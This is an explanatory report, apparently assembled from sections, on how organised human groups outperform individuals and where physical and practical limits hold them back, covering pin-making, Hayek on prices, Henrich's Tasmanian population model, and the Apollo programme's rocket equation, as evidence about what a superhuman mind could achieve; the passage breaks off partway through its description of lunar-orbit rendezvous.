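# Collective human achievement, physical limits, and what they show about a superhuman mind

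## How groups outdo individuals, and the kinds of limit they meet

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, measured for the group as a whole rather than for its members. Businesses, laboratories, armies and whole economies have it in differing degrees. It has let people build airliners, vaccines and power grids that no single person could build or fully understand, though physical law still limits all of these. Both the achievements and the limits bear on how much a superhuman artificial mind could do. Such a mind, which many authors call a superintelligence, would far exceed the best individuals and the best human organisations at most intellectual work. Nobody can examine one yet, but organised groups already do far more than individuals, and there is a long record of what they achieved and where their progress stalled.

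### A toaster from raw materials

In November 2008 Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, began trying to build an electric toaster from materials he dug up himself. He copied the cheapest one he could find, which the British chain Argos sold for £3.94. Thwaites (2011) writes in *The Toaster Project* that he took it apart and counted 404 parts and at least 38 materials. He cut the list of materials to five (steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel) and searched the United Kingdom for them. The project took nine months and 1,900 miles of travel, and it cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the shop price. The Victoria and Albert Museum, which later bought the toaster and its apparatus, says in its catalogue entry, *The Toaster Project*, that this sum covers only his direct spending.

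Thwaites failed at his first attempt with almost every material. Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience*, an article in a design magazine, describes how his home-made furnace produced something like iron that shattered under the hammer, so he smelted ore in a microwave oven instead and went through three ovens. His potato plastic cracked, so he melted down scrap plastic. For nickel he bought eleven commemorative Canadian coins on eBay. The finished toaster had 23 parts, no timer and no spring. When he switched it on at a design conference in Rotterdam, the heating element glowed red and melted after a few seconds. In the comments under *The Toaster Project* (2010), a post on his own website, he reported that he had at least got some warmish bread. He also conceded that he had cheated a good deal, since even taking a train or wearing shoes he had not made meant relying on other people's work.

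Thwaites lacked knowledge, so he had to ask a professor of mineral processing for help, and his best guide to smelting was a sixteenth-century treatise. He also lacked labour and time. He later described a short story by a friend, Alvaro Cassinelli, about someone who has all the knowledge and skill needed to make a smartphone but has to make it alone. That person is limited by how fast one body can move, and Thwaites doubted that a lifetime would be enough. A mind that knew everything about toasters would still need mines, furnaces and a way to operate them.

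### Divided labour and divided knowledge

Adam Smith gave the classic account of why groups produce so much in the first book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He described a small pin workshop where ten men shared about eighteen operations, such as drawing, straightening and cutting the wire. Together they made some 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty, and perhaps not even one. On those figures, the gain is at least 240-fold. Smith gave three causes: each worker grows more dexterous at a single task, nobody loses time moving between tasks, and people who attend to one operation all day invent machines for it.

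His numbers are unreliable. Peaucelle and Guthrie (2011), in *How Adam Smith Found Inspiration in French Texts on Pin Making*, traced them to French descriptions that had copied one another, and found eight or nine trades in the workshops where Smith counted eighteen operations. Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith and Pin Making* (2022), a blog post on their research, gives their estimate that a pin-maker with no division of labour made about 2,000 pins a day. Using that estimate, the gain from dividing the work falls from 240 times to 2.4 times. A 1794 inventory from Bourth in Normandy also suggests a smaller gain. It lists 500 pin-makers in 70 workshops, and the larger shops, where workers could specialise more, were no more productive than the small ones.

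Part of this disagreement arises because Smith compared his ten men with someone who had never learned the trade, while the French figure is for a pin-maker who had. If both figures are accurate (and Smith's twenty is a guess), knowing the trade multiplied a worker's output by about 100, and dividing the work multiplied it by a further 2.4. Most of the advantage came from methods that earlier pin-makers had worked out and passed on. Machines later raised output much further. An editor's footnote to Smith's text, itself taken from an older edition, implies that each worker in the mechanised industry produced roughly thirty times as much as a worker in Smith's day. For the late twentieth century, the Adam Smith Institute's *Of pins and things* gives a second-hand figure of 800,000 pins per worker per day, which it attributes to the economist Michael Munger.

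The French records also show a limit to specialisation. Jean-Rodolphe Perronet, an engineer who timed the operations in 1739, found that fixing the heads took about 61 per cent of all the labour in a pin. The man who cut the wire got through 36,000 pieces an hour. No single workshop could keep him busy for a day, so he went round several. Dividing his job further would not have raised output, because the speed of fixing the heads limited it.

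When people divide the labour of making a complex product, they also divide the knowledge. Leonard Read (1958), in *I, Pencil*, an essay written as a pencil's autobiography, claimed that no person on Earth knows how to make one. He listed what goes into it, including cedar from Oregon and northern California, graphite from Ceylon, clay from Mississippi, a brass ferrule, and an eraser made of treated rape-seed oil and Italian pumice. Production also depended on the people who made the saws, the ships and the loggers' coffee. The president of the pencil company knew only a small part of the process, and nobody directed the whole. Read took this as an argument for leaving people free of government direction. The pencil example is not enough to support that conclusion, since armies and state space programmes also depend on knowledge that no member holds in full. His factual claim is hard to dispute,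 but it reflects the limits of human memory and working lives, and does not show that the full recipe for a pencil is too large for any possible mind.

The economist Friedrich Hayek had already made a stronger version of the argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He separated scientific knowledge, which a well-chosen body of experts might hold, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily and are scattered among millions of people. Hayek asked how anyone can act on them sensibly without first collecting them all.

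Hayek's answer was prices. If a tin mine fails or somebody finds a new use for tin, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them know what happened or where, but they can respond to the change in price alone. Hayek added that even a single mind controlling a small economy, with all the data before it, would need something like prices, because it could not rework every relation between ends and means each time a detail changed.

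Hayek allowed that one mind with all the dispersed information could conceivably reach the same result, but he objected that the information never arrives in one place. A superhuman mind's greater reasoning power does little about that by itself, since the half-empty steamer has to be seen or reported before anyone can reason about it. Sensors and networks have made collecting information far cheaper than it was in 1945, so some of what Hayek thought uncollectable is now ordinary data. How much still can't be collected, especially of what people know but could not put into words, is unsettled.

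### Where the gains come from

*Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists several ways groups outperform individuals. The simplest is working in parallel, as when ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one. Group members can also specialise, which lets a hospital treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors could. Groups also catch errors, because the person who proposes a bad idea is often the last to notice what is wrong with it. Small experiments going back to the 1930s support this.

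Averaging works differently, by cancelling out errors that people do not share. If many people guess the weight of an ox and their errors are independent, the typical error of the average falls with the square root of the number of people. If a hundred people are each off by about 10 kilograms, their average will be off by about 1 kilogram. But if they also share a tendency to guess 5 kilograms too high, the average will be about 5 kilograms too high, and adding more people will not correct it.

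Finally, groups store knowledge. Teaching someone a method takes far less effort than having him rediscover it, so each generation can start from where the last one stopped. Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge and tools improved over generations until no one person could have invented them. In his foreword to Thwaites's book, David Crowley borrows the philosopher Michel Serres's example of a new car, which contains parts invented last decade, a heat cycle that Carnot described almost two centuries ago, and the neolithic wheel. This mechanism reaches furthest of the five because it lets people draw on the work of the dead. It explains most of the hundredfold gap between an untrained pin-maker and a trained one.

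### Coordination cost and serial work

People who work together have to keep one another informed, settle disagreements and make their pieces fit. The time and effort this takes is called the coordination cost. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, gave a simple measure of it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). In a group of n people, each can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible links is n(n − 1)/2. The table gives this number for three group sizes, along with the time each member would spend if every link took just ten minutes a week.

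| People | Links in the group | Links per person | Time per person each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 | about 8 hours |
| 500 | 124,750 | 499 | about 83 hours |

With a hundred times as many people there are more than twelve thousand times as many links, and at 500 the talking alone would fill two full-time jobs for every member. No real organisation works like this. If the 500 instead form a hundred teams of five, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 1,000 links within teams and 4,950 between leaders, under a twentieth of the full count. But what one engineer learns must then pass through two leaders to reach an engineer in another team, and it may not get there at all. Markets remove far more links. Hayek's users of tin need only a price and no link to the mine, but Thwaites could not have learned from a price why his iron shattered.

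Serial work does not go faster with more people, even if coordinating them takes no time, because each step needs the result of the one before. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are involved. Most projects mix serial work with work that can be divided. Suppose a job would take one person 100 days, of which 10 are strictly serial. Ten people would finish it in 10 + 90/10 = 19 days and a hundred people in just under 11, but no number of people could finish it in less than 10. Brooks thought that adding people to a software project that is already late makes it later, since those who understand the work have to stop and teach the newcomers.

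The effort of coordinating and the need to do some work in sequence limit human groups, but they would not necessarily limit a different kind of mind. A mind that took each step in a long chain of reasoning a thousand times faster would finish a thousand times sooner, although its speed would not make concrete set any faster.

### Four kinds of limit, and headroom

Other limits lie in the problem itself, and they differ a great deal in how firmly they hold.

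A hard limit is one that the laws of nature or logic impose on every possible design. For example, no signal can travel faster than light. London and Sydney are about 12,400 kilometres apart in a straight line through the Earth, so a voice on the telephone takes at least 41 milliseconds to travel between them. Better engineering can shorten the delay, but not below that minimum.

A conditional limit follows from a law together with an assumption about the design, and it no longer applies if the design changes. An electric heater gives out at most one unit of heat for each unit of electricity, because energy is conserved and all the heat is assumed to come from the electricity. A heat pump uses electricity to move heat indoors from the cold air outside, so it typically delivers three or four units of heat for each unit of electricity without violating energy conservation. Conditional limits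 are easy to mistake for hard ones because the law is real and the assumption often goes unstated.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. The balls in a lottery drum obey ordinary mechanics, yet nobody can forecast the draw. Suppose each collision multiplies any error in a ball's position by ten. Measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely then lets a forecaster follow the balls for just three more collisions. Cleverness helps very little here, because the forecaster lacks information about the starting state.

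The last kind of limit is the time that experiments take. A grower who raises a new apple variety from seed waits years for the first fruit. He can plant a thousand seedlings at once, and a better grasp of genetics can help him choose more promising parents, but he still has to wait for the fruit before he can taste it. This limit matters less when more is already known. Thwaites switched on his heating element and it melted, which an electrical engineer could probably have predicted on paper. Good theory makes some experiments unnecessary, and a better mind might do without many more, but it would still have to wait for results when existing theory and data don't settle the question.

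Headroom is the distance between the best that anyone has achieved and the hard limit. It can be calculated for a heat pump. If it is freezing outside and 20 degrees indoors, the laws of thermodynamics allow almost 15 units of heat per unit of electricity (the indoor temperature in kelvin, 293, divided by the difference of 20). Machines that deliver three or four units therefore have headroom of about a factor of four, which is less than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). For most human activities, nobody can calculate the headroom. Smith's contemporaries could not have known how many pins a worker could make in a day, and if Munger's figure is right, the answer was at least 160 times what they managed. The metal and the physics were the same in both periods, but getting there took two centuries of work by many people in many industries, so large headroom does not mean that anyone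 could have used it up quickly.

### What kind of superhuman mind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three forms a superhuman mind might take. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform anything that exists now. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, roughly as people think better than other animals.

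Human organisations resemble the collective form most closely on work that divides into many human-sized pieces, according to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety. Bostrom, however, reserved the term for systems far more powerful than any existing group. Adding staff will not produce the other two forms. No company could write an operating system in one minute, however many people it hired. According to AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists would probably not have arrived at general relativity as Einstein did. Nobody can test that judgement, but it is plausible.

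Because of this resemblance, the human record is good evidence about what happens when minds of ordinary speed and quality combine in large numbers, but weaker evidence about a mind that differs in speed or quality. Some of what held people back, such as the time spent in meetings or the length of a working life, might not hold back such a mind. It would still face hard limits, and it would still have to wait for the results of any experiment it could not replace by reasoning.

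Everyone can therefore agree that a superhuman mind would meet limits, but not on where they lie. Large, able and well-funded groups have worked on important problems for decades, and their progress has slowed. One reading is that their results must be near what is possible. The other is that they slowed for reasons particular to those groups, with most of the possible improvement still to be made. Evidence can sometimes distinguish the two. Results close to a calculated bound support the first reading, while a new design or a new kind of searcher that goes well past the old record under unchanged laws supports the second. Eight cases provide such evidence: island toolkits, the Moon landing, chess and Go, gravitational-wave detectors, weather forecasting, medicines, computer chips and mathematics. The question for all of them is whether the human pattern shows that a superhuman mind would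 be held close to what people achieve, or only that it would have limits somewhere.

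## Tasmania: how the size of a population affects what it can make

Tasmania lies about 200 kilometres south of mainland Australia and is four-fifths the size of Ireland. People probably walked there about 34,000 years ago, over land that is now under the Bass Strait. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended, the rising sea flooded that land and cut the Tasmanians off. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tool than the mainlanders across the strait. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the island had held too few people to preserve its most difficult skills. His paper made Tasmania the best-known example of how cumulative culture might depend on population size, though other researchers have disputed nearly every part of his argument.

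Tasmanian Aboriginal people, many of whom call themselves palawa or pakana, live on the island today, and some of the women still string shell necklaces using skills passed down through their families. Almost all written evidence of the older toolkit comes from European visitors and colonists, who saw only some of it. As late as 1977, the archaeologist Rhys Jones, whose excavations supply much of the evidence, wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects that idea, and his argument assumes that Tasmanians were as able as anyone else. Tools are also only part of what people know. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues point out that Tasmanians passed on much of their knowledge through song, dance and stories, which leave no objects for archaeologists to count.

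### What the islanders stopped making

Henrich estimates that the whole Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. Mainland Aboriginal people had almost all of the Tasmanian tools and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, barbed fishing spears, nets and ground-edge axes.

Mainlanders may have taken up some of these tools after the sea had risen, so this gap does not prove that the islanders lost anything. Showing a loss requires archaeological evidence, which is strongest for bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. Henrich counts warm clothing among the losses too, because some of the bone tools were probably used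 to make fitted skins. At the time of contact, Tasmanians wore loose wallaby skins and greased their bodies, while people in southern Australia had snug possum-skin cloaks.

Fishing is a harder case. Fish bones are common in Tasmanian sites between 8,000 and 5,000 years old, then decline, and are absent after about 3,800 years ago. European visitors recorded that the idea of eating fish disgusted Tasmanians. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that the islanders never fished and that the bones came from the stomachs of seals they had butchered. Henrich answers that seal bones still appear in the later layers, after the fish bones disappear, and that his argument does not depend on the evidence about fish.

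Vaesen and colleagues accept only one of these losses as known, the loss of bone points, and they doubt that Henrich's explanation fits it. Tasmanians made a bone point by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After they stopped, they still wove baskets, built bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and mined and traded ochre. If they had lost their hardest skills because there were too few people, they should have lost the canoes before the bone points. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women towed while swimming.

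Henrich, Boyd and colleagues argue in a reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that tools belong to packages. A hunter who cannot make a bowstring has no use for his knowledge of arrows, however simple the arrows are. By the same reasoning, the Tasmanians might have stopped using bone tools because they had stopped sewing. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the reply leaves the details of the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper. For now, the disappearance of bone tools is well established, and the end of fishing is likely but contested. For most of the other items, nobody knows whether the islanders once had them.

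### Why harder skills need more people

Henrich's model explains how a population could lose a useful skill without its people becoming less able. In the model, N people practise a skill such as net-making, and each learner in the next generation tries to copy the best of them. Copying is imperfect, so a typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount α. Learners also vary, because they guess, experiment and make different mistakes. The size of this variation is β, and because of it a few learners end up better than the expert they copied.

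Henrich describes this variation with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail on the high side. It has two convenient properties:

- The best of N people stands, on average, β ln N above the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. Larger groups have better experts.
- The average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the expert. The long tail of lucky learners pulls the average up, so it is a little better than the typical result.

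The next generation's average is therefore higher than the last one's by the expert's lead, less the average loss in copying:

change in average skill = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the two parts cancel, at N = e^(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. If it is 7, the group needs about 616 learners to keep the skill from declining, and if it is 9, about 4,550. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the number by about 2.7. A harder skill needs more people because more is lost each time it is copied. Making up that loss takes a more exceptional expert, and a larger group is more likely to have one.

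Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He halved it because men and women learned different crafts, halved it again to exclude children, and subtracted a fifth for older people unlikely to learn anything new. That left about 800 learners. The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in units of β, for a group of 800 learners and for one of 5,000, a figure chosen for this report to represent a population still in contact with the mainland.

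| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | 5,000 learners | 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| 9 | +0.1 | −1.7 |

When the group shrinks, the easier skill still improves, but more slowly, and the harder one starts to decay. People then switch to versions that are easier to learn, until they reach one that a group of their size can maintain. Henrich sees this pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools became smaller and finer over the same millennia that bone tools disappeared. A gifted person may reinvent the harder skill, but the next learners copy it badly and it fades again, perhaps without leaving a trace.

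The logarithm also limits what extra people can do. To keep a skill of difficulty 9 instead of one of difficulty 7, a group must be more than seven times as large. Better teaching that cut the ratio from 9 to 7 would let the group keep the harder skill without growing.

Critics have examined each of the model's assumptions. Nobody thinks every learner copies the single best expert, so Henrich worked out a version in which people copy their parents part of the time. This slows both improvement and decline but doesn't change the break-even population. Vaesen and colleagues object that the effect disappears if people learn only from their parents, or copy only what is most common, and they cite fieldwork in which parents are the main teachers. Henrich and colleagues reply that learners usually start with their parents and later turn to anyone noticeably better. The Aka, foragers of the Congo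 Basin, told researchers they had learned most skills from a parent. But the same study found that boys also learned from great elephant hunters, and the Aka had recently adopted the crossbow, which their parents could not have taught them to use.

This reply is fairly convincing, since the model needs only some copying of experts, but the model's other assumptions matter more. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Krist Vaesen, 2012) had earlier replaced the Gumbel curve with an ordinary bell curve and found that a fall in population still lowered the level of skill a group could sustain, though by somewhat less. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) defined a complex tool as one whose parts depend heavily on one another, instead of one that is hard to copy, and found that population size then had a much smaller effect.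 Measurements are needed to find out how much population size mattered in practice, since the equation shows only that it can matter.

### Counting tools on other islands

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians simply made sensible choices. Seals and seabirds may have been a better use of a hunter's time than fish, and grease may have kept them drier than clothes. Henrich tests this idea against Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which lies ten degrees further south and has a similar windy, maritime climate. The Ona and Yahgan there also hunted seals and birds and gathered shellfish. But they had bows, barbed spears, seal nets, sewn capes and leggings, and the Yahgan had bark canoes with proper paddles. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they exchanged techniques with people to the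 north.

Henrich also points to the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off Australia's north coast who had little contact with the mainland. They tied with the Tasmanians for last place in a comparison of the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples. The Tiwi are weaker evidence than the Fuegians, because tropical foragers tend to have simple toolkits even when they are not isolated.

Climate matters to the main rival explanation, the risk hypothesis, which holds that people make elaborate gear where a failed hunt could mean hunger, because a more effective harpoon or trap is then worth the extra work. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) that neither the Tasmanian finds nor the fishing gear of Pacific islanders supports Henrich's model. A later review, *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020), claims that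 all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools favour risk over population, and that Henrich's model works only if some individuals reach implausible levels of skill.

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the marine foraging tools of ten Pacific peoples around the time of early European contact, from small island groups up to Hawaii, with about 275,000 inhabitants. They chose islands because the sea limits contact, so an island's population is closer to the number of people who can learn from one another. They scored each tool by counting its working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one, and a baited bamboo crab trap had 16. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones.

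*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern among 40 farming and herding peoples, even after allowing for environmental risk. Studies of hunter-gatherers mostly have not found this pattern. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population with at least one other possible cause. Only two found that population mattered, both among food producers, while four found that toolkits varied only with risk. Vaesen and colleagues add that bigger societies have more specialists, so larger populations could have better tools even if Henrich's account of copying were wrong.

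Henrich and colleagues answer that the hunter-gatherer studies measured the wrong population. The N in the model is the number of people who share knowledge, which they call the effective population. The studies instead used head counts for small local groups. For example, they counted nine Shoshone groups in western North America separately, although the groups intermarried and held rituals together. The counts are also unreliable. For 15 Californian peoples, Henrich and colleagues compared the figures in the main data source with those in a careful review of census estimates, and only one pair matched. The source lists 170 Mono Lake Paiute, while other estimates are 3,640 and 7,032.

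With errors that large, we can learn little from finding no effect. But if researchers can always blame a negative result on a wrong count, it is hard to say which findings on a continent would be evidence against the theory. Islands avoid part of this problem, so Kline and Boyd's comparison is the most informative of these studies, even with only ten cases.

### Arrowheads, knots and paper planes

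Maxime Derex, an evolutionary biologist then at Montpellier, tested the effect of group size in a laboratory. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, he had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of two to sixteen. Each player first watched demonstrations of how to draw a simple arrowhead and a more difficult fishing net, which earned more. Players could then copy or improve on their group's drawings. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that larger groups developed more effective designs. Small groups were also much more likely to lose the net design altogether and settle for arrowheads. Henrich thinks a similar loss of skills happened in Tasmania.

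In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the answer depends on whether the analysis is of individuals or groups. The two findings need not conflict, because a group of sixteen can keep a better net in circulation than a pair can, even if its average member draws a worse one.

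Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and others varied the number of teachers instead. In their first experiment, untrained people learned to use image-editing software from the work of either one or five members of the previous "generation". Over ten generations, performance improved only among those with five teachers. The second experiment began with people who had been taught to tie difficult knots, and the skill decayed faster when each learner had only one teacher. In a History News Network story, Henrich said of this work that for making complex things "it's better to be social than smart". Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found the same advantage for larger groups when 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles.

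*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports the opposite result for paper planes. People built planes after seeing one, two or four made by others. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy, yet flight distances improved over successive generations of builders only when each person saw a single plane. Even then, the gain was no larger than for people who worked alone. Too many examples may have overloaded people's memory, so they could not pick out what made the best plane fly well. A larger population may therefore help only if learners can tell who is worth copying.

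How people are connected matters as well as how many there are. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups*, compared groups whose members could all see one another's work with groups split into subgroups that had only occasional contact. The divided groups were more likely to reach complex solutions. When everyone can see the first good answer, everyone tends to adopt it and stop looking for others. Separate subgroups develop different solutions and can combine them when they meet.

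*Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) describes a computer simulation covering 120,000 years, in which scattered camps kept complex skills even at low population densities, provided they learned them from distant camps at least as fast as they forgot them. Larger populations also tended to have more complex culture, and this correlation rose from 0.27 when camps copied one another at low rates to 0.47 at high rates. If this is right, Tasmania's complete isolation would have mattered more than its small population, since a small group in touch with others can relearn what it forgets.

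### A shared inheritance

In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Muthukrishna and Henrich build a general account of invention on this work. They argue that inventions arise from ordinary people learning from one another across a society, which acts as a "collective brain", rather than from the talented few who usually get the credit. A larger and better-connected society should therefore produce more ideas and lose fewer. Larger modern cities do produce more patents, which fits this account, although they also have more specialists. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (2016), a review of a book by Henrich, the philosopher Ellen Clarke and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes are sympathetic to the book's central claim that humans live in so many habitats because of accumulated culture rather than individual cleverness.

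The evidence that population size was the cause in Tasmania is weak, but the thesis does not depend on that case. The Pacific islands and most of the experiments give it better support, though the paper plane experiment shows that having more teachers does not always help.

Bone, bark and fibre behaved the same on both sides of the Bass Strait, so physics did not keep the Tasmanian toolkit small. The mainlanders' tools are direct evidence that a larger toolkit was physically possible on the island. If Henrich is right, the toolkit was limited by the loss in copying from one person to the next and by the number of people available to make up for it. A mind that copied perfectly would have an α of zero and would not need thousands of others to remember how to make a net.

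Much of what looks like one person's cleverness is inherited from a network of other people. A skilled weaver in Tonga, for example, owes most of her technique to earlier weavers. Henrich and colleagues describe a study by the anthropologist Adrian Bell of Tongan women learning a weaving method that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition. Bell measured how far the learners fell short of their teachers and how much they varied, and found that a skill like this could easily decay if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had lost the method after European contact and had to begin reconstructing it from an old, tattered piece in a museum collection.

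## The Moon landing: 400,000 people and the rocket equation

Apollo was the American programme to land people on the Moon. President Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May 1961, twenty days after the first American spaceflight, which lasted fifteen minutes. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed in July 1969, and five more crews followed. Henrich's Tasmanians may have been too few to keep their hardest skills, but Apollo could draw on a population of nearly 200 million and cost $25.4 billion, so it is a good case for studying what stays difficult when people and money are plentiful. Getting to the Moon still took an enormous amount of fuel, because of a law of mechanics. NASA, the American space agency, also spent more than a year and a half resisting the plan that made the best use of that fuel.

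### Dividing the work

Most accounts, including AP's, say that Apollo took 400,000 people. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a NASA history, gives a peak of 390,000 workers in industry, 33,000 in NASA's own centres and 10,000 in universities. ClearanceJobs' *How government contractors helped send a man to the moon* (2019) gives a slightly lower total from a NASA spokesperson, with 377,000 contractors and 33,200 federal employees. Both counts include everyone who worked for NASA, even those who built weather satellites and planetary probes, so they somewhat overstate Apollo's workforce. In both, about nine in ten people worked for contractors.

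Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, North American Rockwell built the second stage and the capsule, and Grumman built the lander. Thousands of smaller firms supplied parts. The Los Angeles Times' *50 years ago, thousands of everyday heroes made sure America won* (2019) reports that a division of Playtex, the underwear company, made the spacesuits. Each suit had 21 layers. The women who sewed them in Delaware had to get every stitch right, and many had previously made bras and girdles.

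By Brooks's formula, 400,000 people have 80 billion possible links between them. NASA kept the number of conversations manageable through systems engineering, which means deciding what each part must do for the whole to succeed and checking that the parts work when joined. Much of this work concerned interfaces, the places where one team's part meets another's. Engineers on both sides agreed on a document that specified details such as bolt positions, voltages and signals. Each team could then redesign its own part freely, but needed the other's consent to change the interface. If each team has 1,000 members, one such document can replace up to a million links.

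These agreements made late changes hard to accommodate. According to *The Program Management Concept*, a chapter in a NASA history, engineers resented scientists who altered their instruments after the design was settled, because the changes disrupted work on the hardware. NASA's leaders thought this rivalry was useful on the whole because it made each side argue its case better.

Interfaces even influenced what the engineers wanted to build. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995) quotes Max Faget, a leading spacecraft designer, on a landing rocket that NASA considered in early 1962. One NASA centre would have built the engine and Faget's the cabin, and the pilot's fine control of the thrust required many connections between them. Faget's group wanted both sides of this difficult interface in the same building, so they proposed a simpler engine for most of the descent and a small adjustable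 one, which they would build themselves, for the last thousand feet.

### The rocket equation

A rocket speeds up by throwing part of its own mass backwards. Suppose a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm at a speed v relative to itself. Momentum is conserved, so the rocket's gain in speed, du, satisfies m × du = v × dm. Dividing by m gives du = v × dm/m, which means that the gain depends on the fraction of its current mass that the rocket throws away. Adding up all these small gains, as the mass falls from m0 with full tanks to m1 with empty ones, gives the rocket equation:

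Δv = v ln(m0/m1)

Δv is the total change in speed. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky applied the equation to space travel in the late nineteenth century, according to Fourmilab's *Rocket Science*. Rearranged, it gives the ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its final mass, m0/m1 = e^(Δv/v). Each time Δv increases by the exhaust speed v, the required starting mass grows by a factor of about 2.7.

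A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s. A rocket needs roughly another 1.6 km/s to overcome gravity and air resistance on the way up, so reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 km/s. The table shows what that requires at three exhaust speeds.

| Exhaust speed | Starting mass ÷ final mass | Propellant as share of starting mass |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 km/s (kerosene and oxygen) | 23 | 96% |
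| 4.4 km/s (hydrogen and oxygen) | 8.5 | 88% |
| 5.2 km/s (hydrogen and oxygen, no energy wasted) | 6.1 | 84% |

The final mass includes the tanks and engines as well as the cargo. *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation* (2015), Caltech's announcement of a lecture by the astronaut Don Pettit, says that a rocket bound for orbit is 85 to 90 per cent propellant and less than 2 per cent useful payload. Designers ease the problem by building rockets in stages. The equation still applies to each stage, but dropping a stage when its tanks are empty means the remaining fuel does not have to accelerate it.

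The last row of the table shows a limit set by chemistry. Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases about 13.4 million joules per kilogram of the mixture. If all of that energy went into the motion of the exhaust, ½v² would equal 13.4 million, and the exhaust speed v would be about 5.2 km/s. The best hydrogen engines reach just under 4.6 km/s, or 88 per cent of that limit. They fall short because the gas is still warm when it leaves the nozzle and carries some energy away as heat. Even a perfect engine would cut the starting mass by only 28 per cent, from 8.5 times the final mass to 6.1 times.

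The cap is a conditional limit because it assumes chemical fuel. Engineers have ground-tested nuclear engines whose exhaust is about twice as fast. Electric thrusters in space exceed the cap many times over, but they push too weakly to lift anything off the Earth. The rocket equation, however, is a hard limit for any vehicle that carries all the material it expels.

No management method changes these numbers. Apollo's workers could build a bigger rocket than a small team could, but they couldn't get a kilogram into orbit with less propellant than the equation requires. The numbers depend on the planet. *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here* reports Pettit's argument that people might never have left a larger planet. If the Earth were 50% wider and equally dense, the Δv to orbit would also be about 50% larger, and a hydrogen rocket would have to start at about 25 times its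 final mass.

### Three plans for the same law

In January 1961 NASA's leaders compared three ways of reaching the Moon. Direct ascent needed a huge new rocket, Nova, to launch a ship that would land whole on the Moon and then fly home. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, two or more smaller Saturn rockets would launch the parts or fuel for a similar ship, to be assembled or fueled in orbit before it left for the Moon.

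The third plan was lunar-orbit rendezvous. A single rocket would send a ship and a small lander into orbit around the Moon. Two astronauts would go down in the lander while a third stayed in the ship, and the top half of the lander would bring the two back up to dock with the ship. The heat shield and the fuel for the journey home would stay in lunar orbit.

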